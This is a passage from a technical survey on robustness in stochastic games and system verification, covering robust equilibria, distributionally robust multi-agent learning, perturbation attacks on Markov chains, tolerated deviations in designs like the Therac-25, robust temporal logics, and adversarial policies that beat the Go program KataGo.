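A robust equilibrium would have to be an equilibrium at h = 0.5, where the only candidate is for both companies to treat. But at h = 0.55, a company whose rival treats does better by discharging, because it gets 0.55 instead of 0.52. So no profile is an equilibrium in both models, and adding models to the set cannot help, since each one only adds conditions.

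He and Parker give an example in which only one player has a real choice, between two actions whose chances of success lie in overlapping intervals. Suppose both intervals run from 0.4 to 0.6. Whatever the player does, including tossing a coin, there is a model in which switching to one of the two actions would be better. The example therefore has no robust equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply in every model. The player still has a robust strategy in the sense of the earlier sections, since either action guarantees a 0.4 chance of success. For the same reason, a zero-sum game can have a robust value without having a robust equilibrium.

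One remedy is a robust ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating in any model. In the river example, both companies treating is a robust ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.03. That may be enough in practice if changing strategy is itself costly.

Another remedy is to collect more data. It is an equilibrium for both companies to treat whenever h is at most 0.52, so a robust equilibrium exists if measurements narrow the range of h to 0.48–0.52. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 99% confidence interval of that width requires about 6,600 samples.

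### Whom nature opposes

When two sides have opposite goals, nature can be assigned to one of them, but there is no obvious choice when each player has its own goal. He and Parker have nature minimise the players' total payoff, or social welfare. They considered letting one player control the uncertainty, but decided against it because this could be unfair to the others.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn strategies by trial and error, usually use a different model, the distributionally robust Markov game. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*. Each player has its own uncertainty set and judges a profile by its worst case over that set. The sets may differ in size, so some players can be more cautious than others.

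The two choices can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of actions. The following game is an example from He and Parker, with lower payoffs when both players pick A. The unknown p lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both players pick B, their total payoff is 1 + p. Nature minimises this by setting p = 0.2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.4 and player 2 a payoff of 0.8. This value of p is also the worst for player 1, but player 2 does worst at p = 0.4, where it gets 0.6.

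The difference affects whether player 2 switches to A, which would give it 0.7. With welfare-minimising nature, player 2 gets 0.8 if it doesn't switch, so it has no reason to. If it looks at its own worst case, it gets only 0.6 without switching, so it will switch.

The guarantees also differ. If both players pick B, their total is at least 1.2, but their separate guarantees of 0.4 and 0.6 add up to only 1.0 because the two minimums occur at different values of p, 0.2 and 0.4. A regulator who cares about the total should use 1.2, and player 2's owner should use 0.6. Player 2 receives 0.8 in the model with the lowest total, but that amount is not guaranteed. The individual payoffs that He and Parker report for a welfare-optimal equilibrium are not necessarily guarantees either, because they come from the model that minimises the total.

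The two approaches also compare strategies differently. In He and Parker's definition, a player compares its payoffs before and after a deviation within the same model:

min over P of [uᵢ(σ, P) − uᵢ(σ′, P)] ≥ 0.

In a distributionally robust Markov game, it compares one worst case with another, and the two may come from different models:

min over P of uᵢ(σ, P) ≥ min over P of uᵢ(σ′, P).

If all players have the same uncertainty set, every profile that meets the first condition also meets the second, but not vice versa. The second kind of equilibrium is therefore easier to find in principle, and it exists under standard assumptions.

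In the river with h between 0.45 and 0.55, the second definition gives two equilibria without randomisation. If both companies treat, each is sure of 0.52, while a company that switched to discharging would be sure of only 0.45. If both discharge, each gets 0, and a company that started treating might get as little as 0.45 − 0.48 = −0.03. This second equilibrium is absent from the nominal model and arises because the companies are cautious, so neither will pay for a treatment that might not be worth the cost.

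The appropriate definition depends on who is uncertain. If the companies know their river well and only the regulator doesn't, they will respond to the true h, so the regulator needs a profile that is an equilibrium in every model. If the companies are uncertain and cautious, the definition with separate worst cases describes their behaviour better.

### From three players to two

He and Parker's algorithm looks for a robust equilibrium with the highest guaranteed total payoff. Like their zero-sum algorithm, it handles only two sides and interval probabilities. For objectives without a time limit, He and Parker assume that the players reach their targets with probability 1 whatever they do.

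He and Parker expand the game as in the zero-sum case, but nature is now a third player, whose payoff is minus the total of the other two players' payoffs. General methods for three-player games rely on nonlinear optimisation and are slow. He and Parker avoid them by computing nature's best choice for each joint action in advance, which is easy and leaves a game between the two original players.

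In each round, the program does the following for every state:

1. For each joint action, it finds the distribution that minimises the players' total future payoff, using the sorting method from the previous section.
2. It builds a table with two payoffs for each joint action, like those above.
3. It lists the Nash equilibria of the table.
4. It tests whether each of them is a robust equilibrium of the original game, and discards those that fail.
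5. It keeps the remaining equilibrium with the highest total, and uses its payoffs in the next round.

If no equilibrium passes the test in some state, the program stops without a solution. This would happen in the river example if h could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. Nature would set h to 0.45 whenever only one company treats, so the list would include both treating and both discharging. Both equilibria would fail the test, because a company can gain by deviating when h is 0.55.

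### Why the program tests for deviations

Every robust equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the three-player game, so the list of candidates misses none in principle. But some equilibria of the three-player game are stable only in the model that nature picked. In the game with actions A and B, both players picking B is an equilibrium at p = 0.2, with a total of 1.2. Without the test, the program would choose it over both picking A, which has a total of 1. But at p = 0.4, player 2 would deviate from it. The correct answer is both picking A, which is an equilibrium for every p.

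To test a candidate, the program fixes one player's strategy and calculates the most that the other could gain by deviating. Nature's role is now reversed, and it picks the model in which that gain is largest. With one strategy fixed, the problem is an MDP with interval probabilities and an optimistic nature. The program only needs to consider deterministic deviations, since randomising gains nothing against a fixed strategy. The candidate passes if neither player can gain more than ε. For objectives with a time limit, He and Parker set ε to 0.

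The formula for this test in He and Parker's appendix is incomplete. It sets the deviating player's reward in each state to the difference in immediate reward between deviating and following the candidate profile, which leaves out the deviation's effect on the next state. If a deviation brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10 instead of one worth 0, the formula gives a gain of 0 when the true gain is 10. A correct test must also include the change in expected future payoff.

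### The cost of separate goals

He and Parker compared running times with and without intervals on games where the two sides have separate goals. In the robot benchmark, two robots each try to reach their own goal without colliding, and the total is the sum of their probabilities of success. Aloha and medium access are models of devices that share a communication channel.

| Model | States | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Total, exact | Total, intervals |
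|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, size 4 | 226 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Robots, size 8 | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Robots, size 12 | 20,450 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | 3.96 s | 3,306.24 s | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Medium access, smaller | 10,591 | 577.60 s | 614.46 s | 26.10 | 25.88 |
| Medium access, larger | 33,886 | 1,148.02 s | 6,109.14 s | 34.35 | 34.06 |

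For the largest robot model, intervals made the calculation about 340 times slower. In the zero-sum version of the robot benchmark, they only doubled the time for a model of the same size. Across models, the slowdown ranged from 6% for the smaller medium access model to a factor of more than 800 for Aloha, where the extra 55 minutes changed the result by less than 0.01.

Listing all equilibria of a table can take exponential time in the number of actions, and the algorithm must do this for every state in every round. The robust version must also solve two decision problems for each equilibrium. The largest model with separate goals that He and Parker solved had about 400,000 states, compared with more than 2 million for zero-sum games.

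### Learning with many agents

Model checking starts from a given uncertainty set, but in reinforcement learning the agents also have to estimate the nominal model from samples. The number of samples they need can grow quickly with the number of agents, because the next state depends on the joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or almost 10 million, but only 50 individual actions.

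*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) notes that learning a Nash equilibrium can take exponentially many samples in the number of agents, even without model errors to guard against. Finding a robust Nash equilibrium is also computationally hard. According to *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is PPAD-hard even for two players with opposite goals if the rewards are uncertain. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it. Without uncertainty, a linear programme solves such two-player games. That method does not apply when each player guards against its own worst case, because the players' payoffs no longer add up to zero.

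Many researchers therefore aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. If h is 0.55 in the river example, the companies could toss a coin each day to decide which of them treats. Each would get 0.31 on average. A company that always discharged would get 0.275, and one that always treated would get 0.295, so neither gains by ignoring the coin. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time, given the payoffs.

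Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published the first method for robust games whose sample needs do not grow exponentially with the number of agents. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps, Aᵢ the number of actions of agent i, and ε the accepted error. An earlier method by some of the same researchers needs a number of samples proportional to

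H³ S (A₁ × … × Aₙ) / ε²,

while the new method needs

H⁶ S (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / ε⁴.

Both bounds omit logarithmic factors and the same factor of at most H, which depends on the size of the uncertainty sets. Replacing the product with a sum greatly lowers the bound for large groups, but the new bound grows faster with H and 1/ε. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the extra factor is H³/ε² = 100,000. If each agent has two actions, the new bound is smaller only with 23 or more agents. This comparison is rough because it ignores constants and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the two methods solve different kinds of game.

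The difference is in the uncertainty sets. In the standard model, nature can perturb the nominal probabilities separately for each joint action. Shi and colleagues first average these probabilities over the other agents' strategies, then let nature perturb the average. They call these sets fictitious and motivate them with findings from behavioural economics that people tend to judge the overall risk from others' behaviour in this way.

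Suppose that company 1 discharges into normal water while company 2 flips a fair coin to decide whether to treat or discharge. The nominal chance of high water is 0.5 if company 2 treats and 0 if it discharges, which averages 0.25. If nature can move a probability of 0.05 from high to low, a fictitious set applies that error to the average and gives 0.20. With separate errors, nature can lower the 0.5 to 0.45 but cannot lower the 0, so the average is 0.225. For the same size of error, the fictitious set never gives a higher guarantee, because it contains every average that separate errors can produce.

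The method also assumes a simulator of the nominal environment that can sample a next state for any state and joint action. It finds only coarse correlated equilibria, so it does not make Nash equilibria in large groups easier to learn.

### Learning without a simulator

Farhat and colleagues study agents that have no simulator and must learn by acting in the nominal environment, one episode at a time. They measure how much any player could improve its own worst case by deviating in each episode, and add up these gains over all K episodes. If the total grows more slowly than K, the agents approach a robust equilibrium.

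This is provably impossible for some games when the uncertainty sets are balls in total variation distance (half the L1 distance). Nature can add transitions within such balls, so the worst-case model may lead to states that the agents never visit during training and therefore cannot learn to handle. The total grows in proportion to K, and more episodes do not help.

To avoid the problem, Farhat and colleagues assume that each agent has failure states, in which it receives no reward and which the game never leaves. No state can be worse for the agent, so it does not need to explore what the worst case might lead to. The assumption suits a robot that can fall down a staircase, but not the river, where the water level can recover even when it is low.

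Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from all past episodes and uses them to compute robust payoffs. It adds a bonus for actions that the agents have rarely tried, to encourage exploration, and the agents then play an equilibrium for these optimistic payoffs. With failure states, the number of samples needed has the same form as the earlier bound for simulators, H³ S (A₁ × … × Aₙ) / ε² times a factor of at most H. By this bound, learning without a simulator needs few extra samples, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

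With Kullback–Leibler balls, which exclude new transitions, the method works without failure states. However, the bound contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a horizon of H = 5. Farhat and colleagues note that a term based on the smallest positive transition probability can replace this factor. They consider these factors manageable for moderate horizons, but the exponential version of the bound is useless for planning how much data to collect.

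They argue that the dependence on the number of joint actions may be unavoidable, because an agent has to know the whole transition function to find its worst case. In an ordinary game, it can estimate its payoffs directly from samples. They support this with a lower bound that grows with the square root of K times the number of joint actions. But the bound is for Nash equilibria, which can be exponentially hard to learn in ordinary games too, so it leaves open whether agents could learn a robust coarse correlated equilibrium with fewer samples. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses that question for the standard uncertainty sets, and attributes the difficulty to worst-case payoffs not being linear in the transition probabilities.

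### Learning when an equilibrium may not exist

In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) combine their earlier algorithm with learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the result is within a chosen error ε with a chosen probability. Their method learns a two-player game and either returns a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, or reports that no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies exists. If it returns a profile and the game has an exact equilibrium, the profile's total payoff is also within ε of the best exact equilibrium's.

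The method maintains L1 balls around the estimated distributions. These balls contain the true distributions with high probability and shrink as data accumulate. Let Δ be a bound on how much a player's expected payoff can differ between the estimated model and any other model in the set. A payoff can then differ by at most 2Δ between any two models in the set. The gain from a deviation is the difference between two payoffs, so it can differ by at most 4Δ. An exact equilibrium of the true game is therefore a robust 4Δ-equilibrium of the whole set.

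Learning stops when 4Δ is no larger than ε. If the true game has an exact equilibrium, a robust ε-equilibrium must then exist. Any robust ε-equilibrium the solver finds is also an ε-equilibrium of the true game, because the true game is in the set. If the solver finds none, the true game has no exact equilibrium. This reasoning requires a solver that never misses a robust equilibrium and never returns a false one.

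To collect data, the learner computes a joint strategy that maximises the worst-case probability of reaching a state and joint action it has not yet tried often enough. The number of runs it needs is at most proportional to

R² H⁴ S² A / (p ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here R is the largest reward in one step and A the number of joint actions. The number p is the lowest probability, over all pairs of a state and a joint action, with which the learner can reach the pair if it tries to.

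He and Parker tested the method on six small games. Whenever an exact equilibrium existed, the learned profile achieved the same payoff as the profile computed by a solver given the true probabilities. In a game where the players' preferences form a cycle, the method correctly reported in all ten runs that there was no exact equilibrium. In a version of the snowball game from the previous section, which also has no exact equilibrium, it returned an approximate one in which the player hides with probability 0.999. Both answers are correct because the method is not guaranteed to detect every case where no exact equilibrium exists.

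Even small games required a lot of data. With four states, four joint actions, three steps and ε = 0.2, the learner needed 5.9 million runs, because the stopping rule requires an L1 error of at most about 0.011 for every state and joint action. In a game where the players must coordinate for several steps before they receive a reward, the learner needed 43 million runs, compared with 730 million when joint actions were picked at random. When He and Parker varied one quantity at a time, the number of runs grew roughly with the fourth power of H, as in the bound, but it grew more slowly with the number of states than the bound does.

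The learner also has to know in advance which transitions are possible, and it controls both players while it explores. The second assumption fits poorly with self-interested agents. For example, two companies competing for the same river are unlikely to coordinate their pollution so that its effects can be measured. He and Parker hope to relax both assumptions.

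## Measuring how much perturbation a system tolerates

A robust guarantee either holds or fails for one uncertainty set and one threshold. It does not distinguish a system that misses the threshold by 0.001 from one that misses it by 0.5, and engineers often don't know how large a set to choose. Researchers have therefore defined degrees of robustness. Their definitions measure how much an attack can lower the probability of meeting the specification, which deviations a system tolerates, how severe a violation is, or how quickly the value of a game changes as the model changes.

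### Probability lost to an attack

Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, start from a Markov chain C, a property φ, and a perturbation set containing every chain C′ that an attacker could turn C into. The chain is adversarially robust with bound δ if

Prob(φ | C′) ≥ Prob(φ | C) − δ for every C′ in the perturbation set.

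The river becomes a Markov chain once both companies' strategies are fixed. Suppose company 1 always treats its wastewater, company 2 always discharges, and the water is normal. The nominal chance of high water within three steps is 0.5625. An attacker who can change every probability other than 0 and 1 by up to 0.05 can lower this to 0.4995, so 0.063 is the smallest δ for which the definition holds.

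Oakley and colleagues model attackers who can change each probability they control by at most ε. An attacker controls either all transitions out of certain states or only certain transitions, and either can or cannot add transitions that the original chain lacks, which gives four types. The paper's example is a protocol in which devices wait for a random time before sending, to avoid collisions. An attacker who controls a sender can make it wait longer, which slows the traffic but adds no transitions. An attacker who controls a receiver can add transitions by sending false acknowledgements, so that the sender believes a message has arrived when it was never sent.

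In the river, an attacker who controls only the transitions out of normal water can cause a loss of 0.051, compared with 0.0125 for one who controls only the transitions out of low water. An engineer who can measure or protect only one state should therefore choose normal water.

An attacker may cause a loss only if it can add transitions. In the earlier example where both companies always treat and the river starts high, an attacker with ε = 0.05 who can add a transition from high to low water reduces the probability of avoiding low water for ten steps by about 0.40. An attacker who cannot add transitions causes no loss, and neither does one who can only add a transition from high to normal, because normal water always recovers.

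Oakley and colleagues pose three problems: checking whether a given δ holds, finding the best δ, and finding the worst attack. Finding the worst attack also solves the other two, because that attack determines the loss. Although they call the best δ "maximal", it is the smallest δ that satisfies the definition, and every larger δ also satisfies it.

A standard numerical optimiser searches for the worst attack by adjusting the perturbation step by step. One version runs a model checker on the perturbed chain at each step. The other first computes a formula for the probability of φ in terms of the vulnerable transitions, then minimises it. The table shows some running times on random grids.

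| States | Vulnerable transitions | Model checking at each step | Formula computed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.35 s | 0.13 s |
| 25 | 10 | 2.4 s | 125 s |
| 25 | 20 | 4.9 s | timed out |
| 100 | 5 | 12 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 | 10 | 24 s | 720 s |
| 225 | 5 | 59 s | timed out |
| 225 | 20 | 290 s | timed out |

The formula is quick to minimise but soon becomes too expensive to compute.

In both versions, the probability of φ is generally not a convex function of the perturbation, so the optimiser may stop at an attack that is only locally the worst. That attack is still real and is enough to prove that a system is not robust, but it does not rule out a worse one. For reachability, the interval methods described earlier never understate the loss, so they give a bound from the other side, and the true δ lies between the two figures.

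The experiments cover two protocols and a grid world. In the simpler protocol, a sender repeats a message until it arrives, and the chance of delivery within ten steps fell steadily as ε grew. In the other, called Zeroconf, a device joining a network picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and waits ten time steps for an objection from any device that already has it. In the experiment, other devices already had 50,000 of the addresses, and the attacker suppressed their objections. Attacking the first five time steps did more damage than attacking the last five, and attacking all ten did the most.

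In the grid world, a robot follows a fixed policy across a field of 25 squares. Without an attack, it reaches its goal within 200 steps with probability above 95%. With ε = 0.3, an attacker who controlled 20% of the squares and could add transitions reduced this to almost 0. One who controlled 12% and could not add transitions reduced it only to 85%. Because the stronger attacker also controlled more squares, the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding transitions. On a smaller grid, Oakley and colleagues attacked one square at a time. Squares next to a hazard or the goal mattered to every attacker, but the starting square mattered only to those who could add transitions.

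The definition assumes that all the agents' strategies are fixed. In a game, the corresponding loss is the nominal value minus the robust value, for which the coalition can choose a strategy suited to the errors.

### The deviations a system survives

One can fix the property and look for all the perturbations under which it still holds, instead of fixing the perturbations and measuring the damage. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, do this for systems without probabilities. They model a machine and its environment as labelled transition systems, which are states connected by transitions labelled with actions. A trace is a finite sequence of actions. The machine is robust against a set of unexpected traces if the property still holds when the environment can produce those traces as well as its normal ones. The robustness of the machine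 is the largest such set.

Zhang and colleagues' main example resembles the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to fatal overdoses. The operator is supposed to choose X-ray or electron mode, confirm, and fire the beam, and the model is safe if they do. But an operator might choose X-ray by mistake, go back, choose electron mode, confirm, and fire before the machine has finished switching. The patient then receives an X-ray beam without the component that weakens it. In a redesigned version, the operator cannot fire until the switch is complete. Their tool lists the traces that the new design tolerates and the old one does not, including this one.

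*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes deviations as extra transitions in the environment instead of extra traces. It considers only safety properties, so it can ignore missing transitions, since removing behaviour cannot make a safe system unsafe. The analysis lists all maximal safe deviations, which are sets of extra transitions that cannot be enlarged without breaking the property.

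In the river example, if we ignore probabilities and both companies always treat, the model has three transitions: high to high, normal to high, and low to normal. The water starts high, and the property is that it is never low. Six other transitions could be added, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible deviations.

A deviation breaks the property if it contains the transition from high to low, or both high to normal and normal to low. That leaves 24 safe deviations, and two maximal ones cover them all:

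- high to normal, normal to normal, low to low, low to high
- normal to low, normal to normal, low to low, low to high

The river thus tolerates a drop from high to normal or a drop from normal to low, but not both. An engineer who tested each transition separately would miss the danger of combining them. Sets of traces differ because a single trace is enough to violate a safety property. The union of two safe sets of traces is therefore safe, and there is only one largest safe set.

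The number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. To avoid trying them all, Meira-Góes and colleagues add every possible transition at once and then work out which ones must be removed to keep the system out of its error states. Their algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, but with a heuristic that skips redundant cases, it took less than five seconds on every example they tried.

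One of these examples compares the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had hardware locks that stopped the beam from firing too early. Ordinary model checking finds both machines safe if the nurse works as expected. But the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more deviations, including the nurse selecting electron mode and then switching to X-ray. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until the equipment is in position. With this change, it tolerated exactly the same deviations as the Therac-20.

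Another example is a voting machine that a dishonest official can use after a voter leaves without confirming. One requirement is that the official can never confirm a vote, and a stricter one is that the official can never select, cast or confirm one. The machine tolerates the same deviations under both, because an official who can confirm a vote can also select and cast one. If the machine asked for a password at confirmation, the tolerated deviations would differ between the two requirements.

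Many mathematically possible deviations are physically impossible, such as a machine that outputs a part it never received. Meira-Góes and colleagues let engineers exclude these with a formal constraint, but writing one takes expertise. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to list the feasible extra transitions, then checks every combination of them. In a small manufacturing cell with 2¹⁰¹ possible deviations, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 transitions, and the researchers judged 16 of them feasible. The cell tolerated 15 of the 18 together. It did not tolerate a failed unloading of the buffer, because the controller then lets in another part and the buffer overflows.

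The resulting guarantee covers only the transitions on the list, so omitting a transition is more dangerous than including an unnecessary one. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 proposed 16 transitions, 10 of them feasible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 168, 60 of them feasible. The lists shared only five transitions, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible ones. Claude's list had too many combinations to check within 24 hours.

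### Degrees of violation

Specifications often have the form "if the other agents behave well, the coalition achieves its goal". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever its assumption is false, so a single lapse by another agent satisfies the specification whatever the coalition does afterwards.

Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, address this with rATL, a version of the coalition logic ATL that has five truth values instead of two. For the requirement that p always holds, they are:

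| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p fails infinitely often and holds infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

Only 1111 counts as true, and the other values are increasingly severe degrees of falsehood. An implication has the value 1111 if its conclusion is at least as true as its assumption; otherwise, it has the value of its conclusion. A formula with the coalition operator has the highest value that the coalition can enforce whatever the other agents do.

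In Murano and colleagues' example, utility companies must keep a power grid stable if consumers stay within agreed limits. If the implication has the value 1111 and consumers exceed their limits only finitely often, the grid can be unstable only finitely often. If the value is lower, the engineer can still learn from it what degree of stability the companies can ensure.

In the river example, the agents outside the coalition also decide chance events, since rATL has no probabilities. Company 1 must ensure that if company 2 always treats, the water is never low. The river starts high. Under a vindictive strategy, company 1 treats until company 2 first discharges, and then discharges forever. This strategy meets the specification in ordinary logic. But if company 2 discharges once and treats from then on, the assumption has the value 0111. The water may still fall to low and stay there, which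 gives the conclusion the value 0001. The strategy therefore guarantees only 0001.

If company 1 always treats, the water can be low only immediately after a step in which company 2 discharges. So if company 2 discharges only finitely many times, the water is low only finitely many times, and if company 2 treats infinitely often, the water is infinitely often not low. Always treating therefore guarantees company 1 the value 1111.

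The extra truth values do not raise the worst-case complexity. Model checking takes polynomial time for rATL, as for ATL. The algorithm solves a separate two-player game for each truth value, in which the coalition tries to make p hold always, from some point on, infinitely often, or at least once, depending on the value. However, the river and grid specifications put an implication inside a coalition operator, which only the richer logic rATL\* permits. Model checking rATL\* takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as for ATL\*.

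"Small" has a narrow meaning in these logics, because one failure and a million failures both give 0111. A specification could therefore still be satisfied if a consumer lapsed once and a million blackouts followed. The values also don't capture deadlines. These logics suit systems that run indefinitely, where the ability to recover matters more than how long any one failure lasts.

Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, adds probability thresholds. The resulting logic, rPCTL, can express the requirement that if an assumption always holds with probability at least 0.9, then a guarantee always holds with probability at least 0.95. If the assumption instead holds from some point on with probability at least 0.9, the guarantee must hold from some point on with probability at least 0.95, and the same pattern applies to the weaker degrees. Model checking still takes polynomial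 time. The logic describes Markov chains, so all the agents' strategies must be fixed.

If company 1 always treats and company 2 always discharges, then with probability 1 the water is infinitely often low and infinitely often not low. The requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, the water is never low therefore has the value 0011. In an ordinary probabilistic logic, its value would simply be false.

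Zimmermann's definition also allows upper limits on probabilities, but these can produce patterns outside the five values. For example, the probability that p always holds may be below 0.2 while the probability that p holds at least once is 0.2 or more, which gives the pattern 1000. An engineer who wants to limit an attacker's chance of success to 0.2 can avoid this problem by requiring a probability of at least 0.8 that the attack never succeeds.

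### When a small error has a small effect

The loss δ is specific to one value of ε. A related question is whether the loss shrinks to zero as ε does, that is, whether the value of the game is continuous in the transition probabilities.

For a limited number of steps, it always is. Let d be the largest total probability that an error can move in any one next-state distribution. Two models that differ by at most d behave identically at each step with probability at least 1 − d, if one couples their random outcomes as closely as possible. Over k steps, the probability of any event therefore differs by at most

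1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

for the same strategies, and so does the value of the game. With d = 0.05, the limit is 0.14 for three steps, compared with the loss of 0.063 in the river. For ten steps it is 0.40, which the attacker who sends high water to low achieves exactly.

If no payoff changes by more than Δ, a strategy that is optimal in the nominal model is at most 2Δ short of optimal in the true one. The payoff it guarantees can fall by at most Δ, and the best payoff any strategy can guarantee can rise by at most Δ.

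For discounted payoffs between 0 and 1, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, the same reasoning gives a bound of γd/(1 − γ + γd), where γ is the discount factor. With d = 0.05, this is 0.31 for γ = 0.9 and 0.83 for γ = 0.99. As the players become more patient, the bound approaches 1 and becomes uninformative.

Over unlimited time, the value can jump, as it did earlier when the return from low to normal water became impossible. Similarly, if both companies always treat but low water never recovers, the long-run share of time with high water is 1 if high water is certain to stay high, and 0 if it has any chance of falling to low.

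Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, proved that such jumps occur only when the set of possible transitions changes. For two-player games with opposite goals and long-run payoffs, the value is continuous in the relative interior of the set of transition functions, where every transition that the set allows has positive probability. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, restates Solan's 2003 version, in which the values of a sequence of games approach the value of the limit game if every transition that is impossible in the limit is impossible throughout the sequence. Transitions that are possible in the limit need no such condition because their probabilities are eventually positive.

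Even with continuity, a realistic error can cause a large change. Suppose a river switches between clean and polluted with probability 0.001 per step in each direction, so that it is clean half the time. If the chance of becoming polluted is really 0.0015 and the chance of recovering is 0.0005, the river is clean only a quarter of the time. Each error is only 0.0005, but that is half of the assumed probability. An engineer should therefore look at relative errors for rare transitions that matter in the long run.

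Solan's theorem covers the values of games but not the strategies that achieve them. The players have nearly optimal strategies in each game of the sequence, but these may differ from one game to the next, so a player who doesn't know which game is the true one may not know which strategy to use. Neyman poses as an open problem whether each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal in all sufficiently close games and over all sufficiently long periods. Neyman proves a result of this kind for errors in the players' time preferences. In any finite game between two opposed players, one strategy can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar ways of discounting the future. Such a strategy may have to depend on the history of play, even though a memoryless one would be enough if the time preferences were known exactly.

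In some easier cases, one strategy is nearly optimal in every game close enough to the nominal one. For turn-based games, it is enough to consider deterministic memoryless strategies. There are finitely many of them, and what each one guarantees changes continuously as long as the possible transitions stay the same, so a strategy that is optimal in the nominal game stays nearly optimal under small perturbations of this kind. For reachability games with simultaneous choices and small intervals around the nominal probabilities, He and Parker show that one strategy approximately guarantees the lowest value of any game within those intervals. By Solan's continuity theorem, the values of these games are all close together, so this strategy is nearly optimal in every one.

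### Four measures of one river

Different measures can rank the severity of two perturbations differently. In the table, both companies always treat and the river starts high. The loss is how much the probability of avoiding low water for ten steps falls. The truth value is for the requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, the water is never low.

| Change to the model | Loss over ten steps | Tolerated? | Truth value | Long-run share of high water |
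|---|---|---|---|---|
| High falls to normal with probability 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 1111 | 0.95 |
| High falls to low with probability 0.001 | 0.01 | No | 0011 | 0.998 |
| High falls to low with probability 0.05 | 0.40 | No | 0011 | 0.91 |
| The same, and low water never recovers | 0.40 | No | 0001 | 0 |

The set of tolerated deviations is the same for the last three rows because it does not depend on probabilities. But it is the only measure that an engineer can compute without first choosing the size or kind of perturbation, so it is useful early in a design, before anyone has estimated probabilities.

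The loss distinguishes a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.05, but a ten-step property does not capture whether the river recovers after the first failure. The truth value reflects recovery but not how often failures occur.

Whether the long-run share of high water changes continuously as the probability of falling to low shrinks to 0 depends on whether low water recovers. If it does, the share approaches 1, and a better estimate of a small probability hardly changes the result. If low water never recovers, the share is 0 for any positive probability, so the engineer has to establish that the transition is impossible.

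## Testing and verifying learned agents against adversaries

A trained neural network is also a strategy, because it maps an agent's observations to an action. But nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do in every state, and the games such networks play are often far too large for a model checker. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷² states.

Once a trained network is fixed, an opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which the network is part of the environment. The highest win rate any opponent can achieve in this MDP determines what the network guarantees. In small games, a model checker can compute this rate exactly. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) fixes the trained strategies of all agents, which leaves a Markov chain to check. Leaving one agent's strategy open would let the checker find the worst case over that agent's behaviour.

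In large games, researchers train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, against the agent and count how often it wins. This gives only an upper bound on the win rate the agent can guarantee. If the opponent wins 70% of games, the agent can guarantee at most 30%, apart from sampling error. A rate of only 5% doesn't establish that the agent is safe, because a better opponent may exist.

### Superhuman Go programs

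In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversarial policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary had to play legal moves, but it could query a copy of KataGo's network on any position.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo without look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. They then blocked such passes with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. This adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far it looks ahead), and 72% with 10 million visits. KataGo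 is much stronger than the best humans at both search settings, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. A program's results against ordinary opponents therefore do not usefully bound its worst-case performance.

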